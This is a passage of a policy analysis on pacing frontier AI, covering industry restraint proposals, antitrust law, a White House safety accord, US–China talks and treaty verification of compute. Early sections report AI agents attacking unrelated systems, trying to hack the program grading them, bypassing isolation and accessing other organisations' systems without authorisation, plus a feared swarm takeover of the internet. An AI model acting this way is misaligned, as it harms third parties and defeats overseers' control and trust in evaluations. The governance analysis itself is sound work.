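The companies' leaders revived the idea of restraint in 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had long argued for building AI carefully while competing commercially. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that two developments convinced him this was no longer enough. First, AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

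Amodei thinks the pause that some researchers proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to act coherently or to deceive anyone seriously, and researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He thinks this objection no longer applies, since researchers can now study how alignment fails in the models themselves. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

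His plan has three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company admits a team of them to check that it follows its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others, and asked governments to require it of its competitors.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei concedes that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
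3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps need not follow strictly in this order. They do, however, demand very different things of a company's rivals. Anthropic can admit evaluators alone and lose little by it. It can't slow down alone for long without losing customers to companies that don't, so the second step relies on reciprocity, and the evaluators are there to make breaches visible. Amodei's precedent for them is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Bank supervisors, though, have legal powers over the bank, while an evaluator whom a company admits voluntarily can lose access if the company changes its mind. (What evaluators have found so far is a matter for the section on evidence.)

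*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which objects to letting the industry regulate itself, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. On 29 September Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model", as Rugaber and colleagues report. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before. But on the day of the interview it also launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Both actions could be consistent with pacing, because Altman gave no rate of progress against which anyone could check his statement.

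### The antitrust problem

On 18 September, soon after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly supported slowing AI development, chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that this support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

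American competition law makes pacing risky for companies. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and a promise to release better products more slowly closely resembles a promise to limit output. A court can infer an agreement from conduct, even if nothing is in writing. The subscribers still have a difficult case, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must allege more than parallel behaviour, and it is not clear that executives who separately praise the same essay have promised each other anything.

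If the companies did make such a promise, good intentions would be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is dangerous. Courts are generally more tolerant of shared technical standards, and they allow competitors to lobby together even for regulation that would reduce competition. So the chiefs face much less legal risk when they ask Congress to slow all of them down than when they arrange it among themselves.

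Anyone drafting an informal pacing agreement among companies faces a trade-off between making it binding in practice and avoiding antitrust liability. A clear limit with monitoring and penalties would do the most to make the companies keep their word, but it would also give a plaintiff the best evidence of a cartel. A vague statement of shared concern is legally safer because it doesn't commit the companies to anything.

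The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know which discussions the government considers lawful, but private plaintiffs could still sue, as they did here. A law or government order requiring pacing would protect companies much better, but pacing would then no longer be an informal understanding.

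### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most detailed informal agreement on AI so far came eleven days after the lawsuit, and it does not mention pace. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a state dinner for President Xi, where Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and circulated a draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Huang gathered support among the other guests before a White House lunch on 29 September, where the executives agreed to the accord. The process took about a week.

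Six people signed with President Trump: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Microsoft develops its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic (New Vision, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, 2026).

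The text, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is under 400 words long. It starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its contents closely. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of controls and audits:

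1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that the models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. *An internal team.* The team has the authority to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
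3. *An external auditor or evaluator.* This independent party makes its own assessment of whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. *An independent committee of the board of directors.* The committee oversees the other layers, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. In the final paragraph, they acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but commit to them regardless.

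The design resembles one the Basel Committee recommends for banks, in which the people running a business manage its risks, a separate team checks them, auditors check both and the board oversees everything. It is a sensible way to stop one department from hiding a problem. The clause on hacking responds to a specific series of failures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and notes that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

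Much of this was not new to the signatories. Deutscher (2026) observes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the leading companies already had internal controls of this kind, which did not always work. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach, for example, had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. The external audit and the board committee could add more, depending on how independent they turn out to be.

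#### What "morally binding" leaves out

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that the companies "have to self-police". When the six companies signed it, the text had no deadlines or penalties, and it gave nobody the power to stop a release. An auditor who finds that a company's controls don't work reports this to a committee of the company's own board. The committee must make sure the company fixes the problem, but it doesn't have to hold back the model in the meantime. The Accord also gave no supervisory authority the job of comparing the six companies or telling the public which had complied. In the terms of Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, the Accord is low on obligation, fairly low on precision and very low on delegation.

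Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in New Vision, asked who would punish a company that ignored the principles. He said an audit will not stop incidents like the recent ones, but he thought such voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside", especially while calls for regulation grow louder. A public promise can acquire legal weight indirectly. In the United States, for example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a company's broken public promise to consumers as a deceptive practice. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

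A voluntary code normally gets its force from the threat of new law, but that threat is unusually weak here. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and Congress is at an impasse. Speaker Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force. On 21 September, more than twenty countries called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models, but the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia did not join them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the Accord as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, whereas Amodei called it only "a start". If most of Washington shares Sacks's view, the mention of future laws in the Accord's final paragraph puts little pressure on the companies.

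Lawsuits put more immediate pressure on companies. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic warned prospective investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company that publicly promised to control its models and then failed to do so will find such cases harder to defend. This gives the Accord some force after an accident but does little to slow a company that has not yet had one.

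#### What the signatories have done since

The administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It held its first official meeting on 15 October, adopted its charter and began 120 days of work, which would end in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force commissioned a study from the president's council of science and technology advisers. The study will assess risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, in biosecurity and dual-use applications, and in the control and accountability of models.

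The Accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when the task force met the six companies, more than nine weeks after the signing. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review their compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

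These dates are an improvement because by early January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that has none will clearly have missed a deadline. But most of the dates are for starting things, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired on 31 December would have one month before the board committees are due to meet, so the committees may well review compliance before any auditor has reported. The companies also write the minimum standards for their own controls, as banks did with their models, so a standard could be in place on time and still be too low.

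Even so, there is reason to expect reasonable compliance, because the Accord does not ask any company to give up a lead.

### Washington and Beijing

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, which also gave Zuckerberg his idea, the United States and China reached an understanding to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the US also announced a bilateral dialogue on AI. A few days later, Trump played down the idea of cooperation: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

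An incident channel is the easiest of the four aims to achieve, but it can still fail if nobody has to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though their militaries had been linked by telephone for years. The US–Soviet hotline of 1963 was set up by a signed memorandum whose annex specified the circuits and equipment. An agreement on an AI channel needs at least as much detail, including who staffs the channel, what counts as an incident and how soon a government must report one.

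The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Accounts of what they agreed differ. Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). China said they should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

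The versions are compatible but cover different things. China's phrase could apply to every AI system, civilian or military. Bessent's covers only military decisions, but it goes well beyond the pledge on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in 2024. His wording also does not define "involved". An officer who approves a computer's list of a hundred targets in an hour is involved in the decision, and so is one who examines each target for a day. If American intelligence found that a Chinese drone unit worked in the first way, Washington could not cite a sentence that China had accepted and then broken. Beijing could give the same reply about goodwill that Russia gave in 2004, and so could Washington if the positions were reversed.

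An unwritten understanding spares both leaders a fight over wording, and SALT II shows that an agreement can guide behaviour even if it is never ratified. But SALT II had a detailed signed text, so each side knew which missiles it was supposed to limit.

### A drafting checklist

An informal agreement can be precise. Drafters can add each of the features below without making it a treaty, and anyone judging a proposal can look for them. The last column applies the list to the White House Accord as it stood in early December 2026.

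| Item | What the draft should contain | The White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Written text | One published text that every party accepts in the same words, with agreed translations | Yes |
| Named duties | Who must do what, for which models, and how an outsider could tell | Four layers of control, in general terms |
| Dates | A deadline for the result as well as for the first step | Dates for hiring auditors and setting standards, none for a finished audit |
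| A body that reports on compliance | A named body outside the parties' control that publishes who has complied | None; each auditor reports to the company's own board |
| A stated consequence | What follows from a confirmed breach, and who decides on it | None |

An agreement needs more of these when a party could gain more by cheating. An incident channel can work with only the first three. A common testing standard also needs the fourth, because otherwise each party will describe its own compliance, as the companies did after Seoul. A pacing agreement needs all five, and the consequence has to outweigh the lead that a cheating party could build before it is discovered.

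The consequence for a breach is the hardest item to draft. Governments can promise each other a graduated response, such as suspending their own restraint for a fixed period, so that one breach does not end the agreement. Companies have less freedom, because those that jointly punish a competitor could face another antitrust suit. They would do better to name a consequence that a government imposes, such as refusing to buy models from a company whose auditor has reported an uncorrected failure.

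## How a treaty would work and where treaties fail

A treaty can set up a body that reports on compliance and state a consequence for breaches, both of which the White House Accord leaves out. It can also require each government to restrain its companies by law, which would largely avoid the antitrust problem. But a treaty restrains a state only if the state ratifies it, complies with it and does not withdraw.

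### What a treaty adds

A treaty binds the state, whoever governs it. In July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, but Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over its obligations under the treaty, which entered into force in 1994. By contrast, Russia later described Gorbachev's informal promises of October 1991 as goodwill gestures.

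A later government can still leave a treaty. A US president needs the Senate's consent to join one but, in practice, not to withdraw. George W. Bush took the country out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote, and Donald Trump did the same with the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

The domestic laws that carry out a treaty can be harder to undo than the treaty itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives two American examples. After the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. In 1998 it passed a statute to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. If a president withdrew the United States from the Montreal Protocol, companies would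 still have to obey the Clean Air Act until Congress changed it. But domestic law can also weaken a treaty. The 1998 statute lets the president refuse an international inspection of any American facility on national security grounds.

Treaties can also give states a right to inspect one another. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could wait outside a former missile factory and weigh, or sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. When a treaty grants such a right, turning inspectors away, which would otherwise be allowed, becomes a breach, and other states can respond without first proving what the inspectors would have found.

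The World Trade Organization has one of the most developed systems for settling disputes and imposing penalties. A panel decides whether a member has broken the rules. If the member does not comply with the ruling, the winning state may raise tariffs against it in proportion to the damage. But in December 2019 the organization's appeals body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments, and a losing member could then stall a ruling by appealing it. Most treaties have much weaker penalties. Under the Vienna Convention, a serious breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to suspend or end it, which is roughly what would happen under an informal agreement.

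### The Senate and the executive agreement

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs substantial support from both. The Senate approved New START, a successor to START I, by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. In 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests. Senators could object to an AI treaty on the same grounds if they doubted that anyone could detect small data centres.

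China has no comparable hurdle, because the standing committee of its legislature ratifies treaties and in practice does not defy the leadership. Chinese negotiators therefore run the greater risk that the other side will sign a treaty and never ratify it.

A president can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs by making an *executive agreement*, which binds the country in international law just as a treaty does. More than nine in ten of the binding agreements the United States has made since the Second World War take this form. In a *congressional-executive agreement*, both houses of Congress approve the deal by simple majority. The Senate passed the law implementing the North American Free Trade Agreement by 61 votes to 38 in 1993, too few for a treaty. In a *sole executive agreement*, the president relies on powers the office already has.

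A sole executive agreement is the quickest route but gives the president no new power over companies. In 2023 President Biden used an existing statute on defence production to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A 1961 arms control statute bars presidents from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. It is unclear whether the statute would cover a limit on private training runs, but it might well cover a limit on the Pentagon's own models.

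Scholars disagree about whether other countries should trust executive agreements less than treaties. Julian Nyarko found that treaties last longer and argued that this signals firmer commitment. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, disputes that inference. Two states might well choose a short agreement because they expect the technology to change, and still keep it faithfully while it lasts. For pacing AI, approval by both houses of Congress looks most practical, because Congress could pass the necessary domestic law in the same act.

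### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The treaty covers AI systems from design to decommissioning (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

The parties must keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must adopt measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability, and provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates. They must assess and manage risks, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but each government makes that decision itself. Governments report on their own progress to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties.

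The convention has broad exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still comply with international law. Research and development is also exempt until a system becomes available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For controlling the pace of frontier AI, the research exemption matters even more than the military one, because a company could train a model far more capable than any before it without doing anything the convention regulates.

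The terms for private companies are loose. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other private activity, but it can choose between applying the convention's rules and taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records three choices so far. Norway will apply the convention's rules to private companies. The European Union will do so through its AI Act, which already binds those companies. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them.

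The convention is not in force, despite claims online that it took effect in November 2025. As of 23 October 2026, twenty states and the European Union had signed it, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The European Union is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. At least three months must then pass after the fifth ratification, so even if four more states, at least three of them members, ratified in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 2027.

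### A draft agreement to halt the frontier

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until someone knows how to build it safely. Unlike the Council of Europe's convention, their draft, published in November 2025, contains detailed limits, inspections and penalties, but no government has adopted it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will to do so does not yet exist.

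The draft sets two compute thresholds for training new models:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer discloses its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

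A separate limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of existing models. These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They set the limits low to leave a margin for error and because developers need less computing power each year to reach a given capability.

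A limit on computing power would fail as algorithms improved, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training across many scattered sites, and better AI chips. Each country would have to penalise researchers who did prohibited work. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

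The research ban may be the hardest part to carry out in the United States. Since 1946 American law has automatically classified certain information about nuclear weapons, even if a private person discovers it. The courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped the leading case in 1979. A treaty can't override the Constitution, so a ban on publishing AI research would face the same free speech challenge.

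#### Why Washington and Beijing would do the checking

The draft has an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body that coordinates inspections and proposes rule changes. The technical body's director can tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Other countries can join the agreement and may later gain seats on the council.

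An earlier treaty draft by MIRI researchers put a central international authority in charge of verification. In the November 2025 draft, the United States and China each run their own verification effort, and the technical body must share everything it learns with both. Scher and colleagues expect each country to insist on evidence that its own analysts have assessed. The two countries already have satellites, intercepted communications and spies, while no international body has ever had intelligence capabilities on the scale this task would need. Governments also give up less autonomy if they do their own checking.

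The word "agreement" suits this looser structure because Scher and colleagues expect several separate agreements to cover different parts of the draft, just as separate treaties created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), limited the spread of nuclear weapons and cut the superpowers' arsenals. The word also leaves open whether the United States would join through a treaty approved by the Senate or an executive agreement. But the draft is not an informal understanding, because its duties would bind states as firmly as those of any treaty.

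### Checking chips and data centres

Verification would begin with AI chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and few companies can make them. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, an Nvidia chip used as the unit of measurement, into a declared facility and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips and have inspectors witness the destruction of broken ones.

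Some parts of this system rest on methods that inspectors already use elsewhere, while others don't yet exist.

| What inspectors need to know | How they would find out | How well it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, power use, sales records | Well for sites with 100,000 chips, and probably for those with 10,000 |
| Where the small clusters are | Compulsory reporting, police searches, whistleblowers | Unclear for 1,000 chips, and perhaps poorly below 100 |
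| Where new chips go | Monitoring of factories and sales | Well while a few companies dominate, though China is building its own supply chain |
| Whether chips are training a model or only running one | Cameras, power and network measurements, repeating a sample of the declared work | Plausibly with inspectors on site; secure remote monitoring does not yet exist |
| Whether an existing model is doing forbidden research | Monitoring of what users ask it to do | Unknown |
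| Whether people are doing forbidden research | Interviews, auditors inside organisations, intelligence | Probably well for large projects, poorly for a few people with ordinary computers |

Small hidden clusters are a serious problem because they can complete large computations quickly. By Scher and colleagues' figures, sixteen H100s would need about two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, a hundred would need about four months, and a thousand would need about twelve days. A thousand hidden chips could finish a banned training run before inspectors had any reason to look for them. With 2025 methods the resulting model would not be superintelligent, since DeepSeek's V3 took three times as much computation and is not superintelligent, but the same chips could then carry out larger runs.

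At declared sites, inspectors would need to distinguish training from *inference* (running a finished model). One method is to connect the chips with slow cables. With the algorithms of 2025, chips must exchange far more data during training than during inference, so chips on a slow network can only do inference. But researchers could find ways to train with less communication, so the draft bans that research. The distinction is also becoming less clear, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt many tasks and learn from the scored results, and those attempts are inference.

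Monitoring devices built into the chips would make inspections less intrusive. Scher and colleagues, relying on estimates from 2024, expect devices secure against a capable government to take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since then. Until such devices exist, foreign inspectors would have to work inside data centres, and the owner would have to switch off any chips whose activity the inspectors could not verify. That rule is safe, but gaps in the monitoring technology would leave chips idle, which would be costly for their owners.

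The IAEA has monitored sensitive sites in many countries for decades, and it uses more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals. But its inspectors track nuclear material, whose weight and radiation they can measure. AI inspectors would have to tell one computation from another, often without seeing a company's data or a government's secrets. The draft also permits less intrusive checks at sensitive military and intelligence data centres, where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

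### Penalising a great power

Under the draft's dispute procedure, a country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party may take "Protective Actions" against a country or group trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country has joined the treaty. These include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker must explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat has ended, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

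Scher and colleagues derive this power from the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. The Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", so bombing a data centre because of what its owner might build would stretch the text very far. Parties to the agreement could promise not to object to such a strike, but that promise would not cover countries outside it.

These threats are credible against a small country, but much less so against the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons. Either could also block the council from acting against it, since the council can act only if both agree. Either could even veto a surprise inspection on its own territory. The draft borrows the idea of such inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but there an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's executive council vote to stop it. Even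 so, no member has requested one in more than twenty-five years.

If the two main parties suspected each other, they would have to rely on their own intelligence and the threat to start racing again, as they would under an informal agreement. The draft treaty would still give them better evidence, because inspectors would work continuously at declared sites and each side could compare a register with its satellite images. Adopting the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule would also help, though a council of two would need outside members for the rule to work.

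On paper, a country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues found little precedent for so strict a withdrawal clause, and they note that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. Among other options, they suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that permanently shut down the chips. The switches would make the penalty for withdrawal nearly automatic, but they would also let each country cripple the other's data centres during an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

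### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the weakness of a ban that provides no way to check compliance. Its parties may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, gives nobody the right to inspect. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where five countries, including the Soviet Union and later Russia, have had a veto.

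The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, the governments that keep the treaty's records. Soon after signing, it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme behind a network of apparently civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a breach, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western governments got detailed evidence only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

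Detection thus took about fourteen years from the convention's entry into force. A country that broke an AI treaty would need far less time to build a decisive lead. The case also weakens Scher and colleagues' hope that whistleblowers will expose secret projects. Their draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers like Pasechnik, but a closed state kept a very large workforce quiet for well over a decade.

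*Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* nevertheless argues that bans like this one matter even when states violate them. The paper notes that only Syria has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and that scientists could not admit to working on them. This stigma probably makes it harder for a government to recruit talented people or build on published work. A ban on some kinds of AI research could have a similar effect, since most researchers want a legal career. It would do much less to stop a government that already employed the researchers it needed.

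States negotiated a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft on the grounds that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. AI companies and intelligence agencies could make the same objections to inspections of data centres. Signing a general ban on the assumption that verification will follow is therefore risky.

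### A treaty that ran out

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, New START provided for inspections. It entered into force in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each country could make up to eighteen inspections a year, and together they made more than 300. They also exchanged data on their missiles and bombers.

The United States and Russia stopped inspections under New START in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty had an initial term of ten years and allowed one extension of up to five, which the two countries had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026.

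In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did too. When the treaty expired, Trump declined to extend it and called for a new and better one. Within a week, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Restraint then depended on the same kind of conditional statement that had sustained SALT II, with no binding limits and no inspections. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show how many warheads each missile carries.

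A fixed term can be the right choice because it lets states accept limits they would refuse to accept permanently and forces them to revise outdated rules. Scher and colleagues chose unlimited duration with a review every three years, so that their agreement would not end merely because relations were bad when a term expired. Under either arrangement, a party can stop inspections while the treaty remains in force.

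### Do treaties change what states do?

Individual cases can support almost any view of treaties, so Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues reviewed all the quantitative studies they could find on the effects of treaties among more than two countries. In a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they reported finding 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 with better methods. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade, they converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A Z-statistic measures how clearly a study distinguished an effect from zero, so it is a poor guide to the effect's size.

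*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises research that found treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. A few treaties were followed by worse outcomes. For instance, studies found more child labour after countries joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

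Among treaties outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with success. Treaties negotiated in larger forums also tended to have weaker effects, perhaps because negotiators dilute a text until everyone can accept it.

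#### What would have happened without the treaty

To measure a treaty's effect, a researcher has to estimate what its members would have done without it. Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because countries choose which treaties to join. If mostly peaceful countries join a disarmament treaty, they might have been just as peaceful without it. The political scientist Jana von Stein made this objection in 2005 to research on countries' commitments to the International Monetary Fund. Simmons and Hopkins, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), replied that a treaty can both attract states that already intend to comply and make them comply more than they otherwise would.

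Selection could account for some of the positive findings on trade treaties. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, reran 94 statistical models from sixteen earlier studies, using outcomes that membership of the world trade system should hardly affect. Membership had a statistically significant "effect" in 34 per cent of these tests, when chance alone would produce about 5 per cent at the usual threshold. Members evidently differ from non-members in ways that standard methods miss. The article predates the 2022 synthesis, so it does not refute it, but combining many studies that share a bias does not remove that bias.

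The finding on enforcement has a similar weakness. States accept penalties more readily when they already expect to comply, so treaties with penalties may do better partly because their members were more willing from the start. There is also little good evidence on the treaties that most resemble an AI agreement. The synthesis left out treaties between only two countries, such as START I, the INF Treaty and New START. And when a security treaty aims to prevent a rare disaster, researchers may have very few events to study, even if the treaty works.

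The synthesis also found larger effects at signing than at ratification or entry into force. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*, Poirier suggests that the negotiations, with their publicity and contact between governments, may matter more than enforcement years later. If so, talks on an AI treaty could do some good even if the Senate never approved the result. But governments tend to sign treaties when they are already changing their policies, which would produce the same pattern.

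The synthesis is still a good reason to be sceptical of an AI treaty that offers only reports and meetings, as the Council of Europe's convention does. It is compatible with the earlier result that fast detection matters more than an added penalty. In that model, detection deters cheating only because the rival responds by racing. When a government mistreats its own citizens, other governments lose little and often do nothing, so exposure alone changes little. When a country breaks a trade rule, its trade partners lose, and they can retaliate by raising their own tariffs.

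Under a pacing treaty, as under a trade treaty, each party could respond to cheating by ending its own restraint. But a country can't give back a lead in AI once the dispute is over, the way it can lower a tariff again.

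## Compare the time each route takes with the time available

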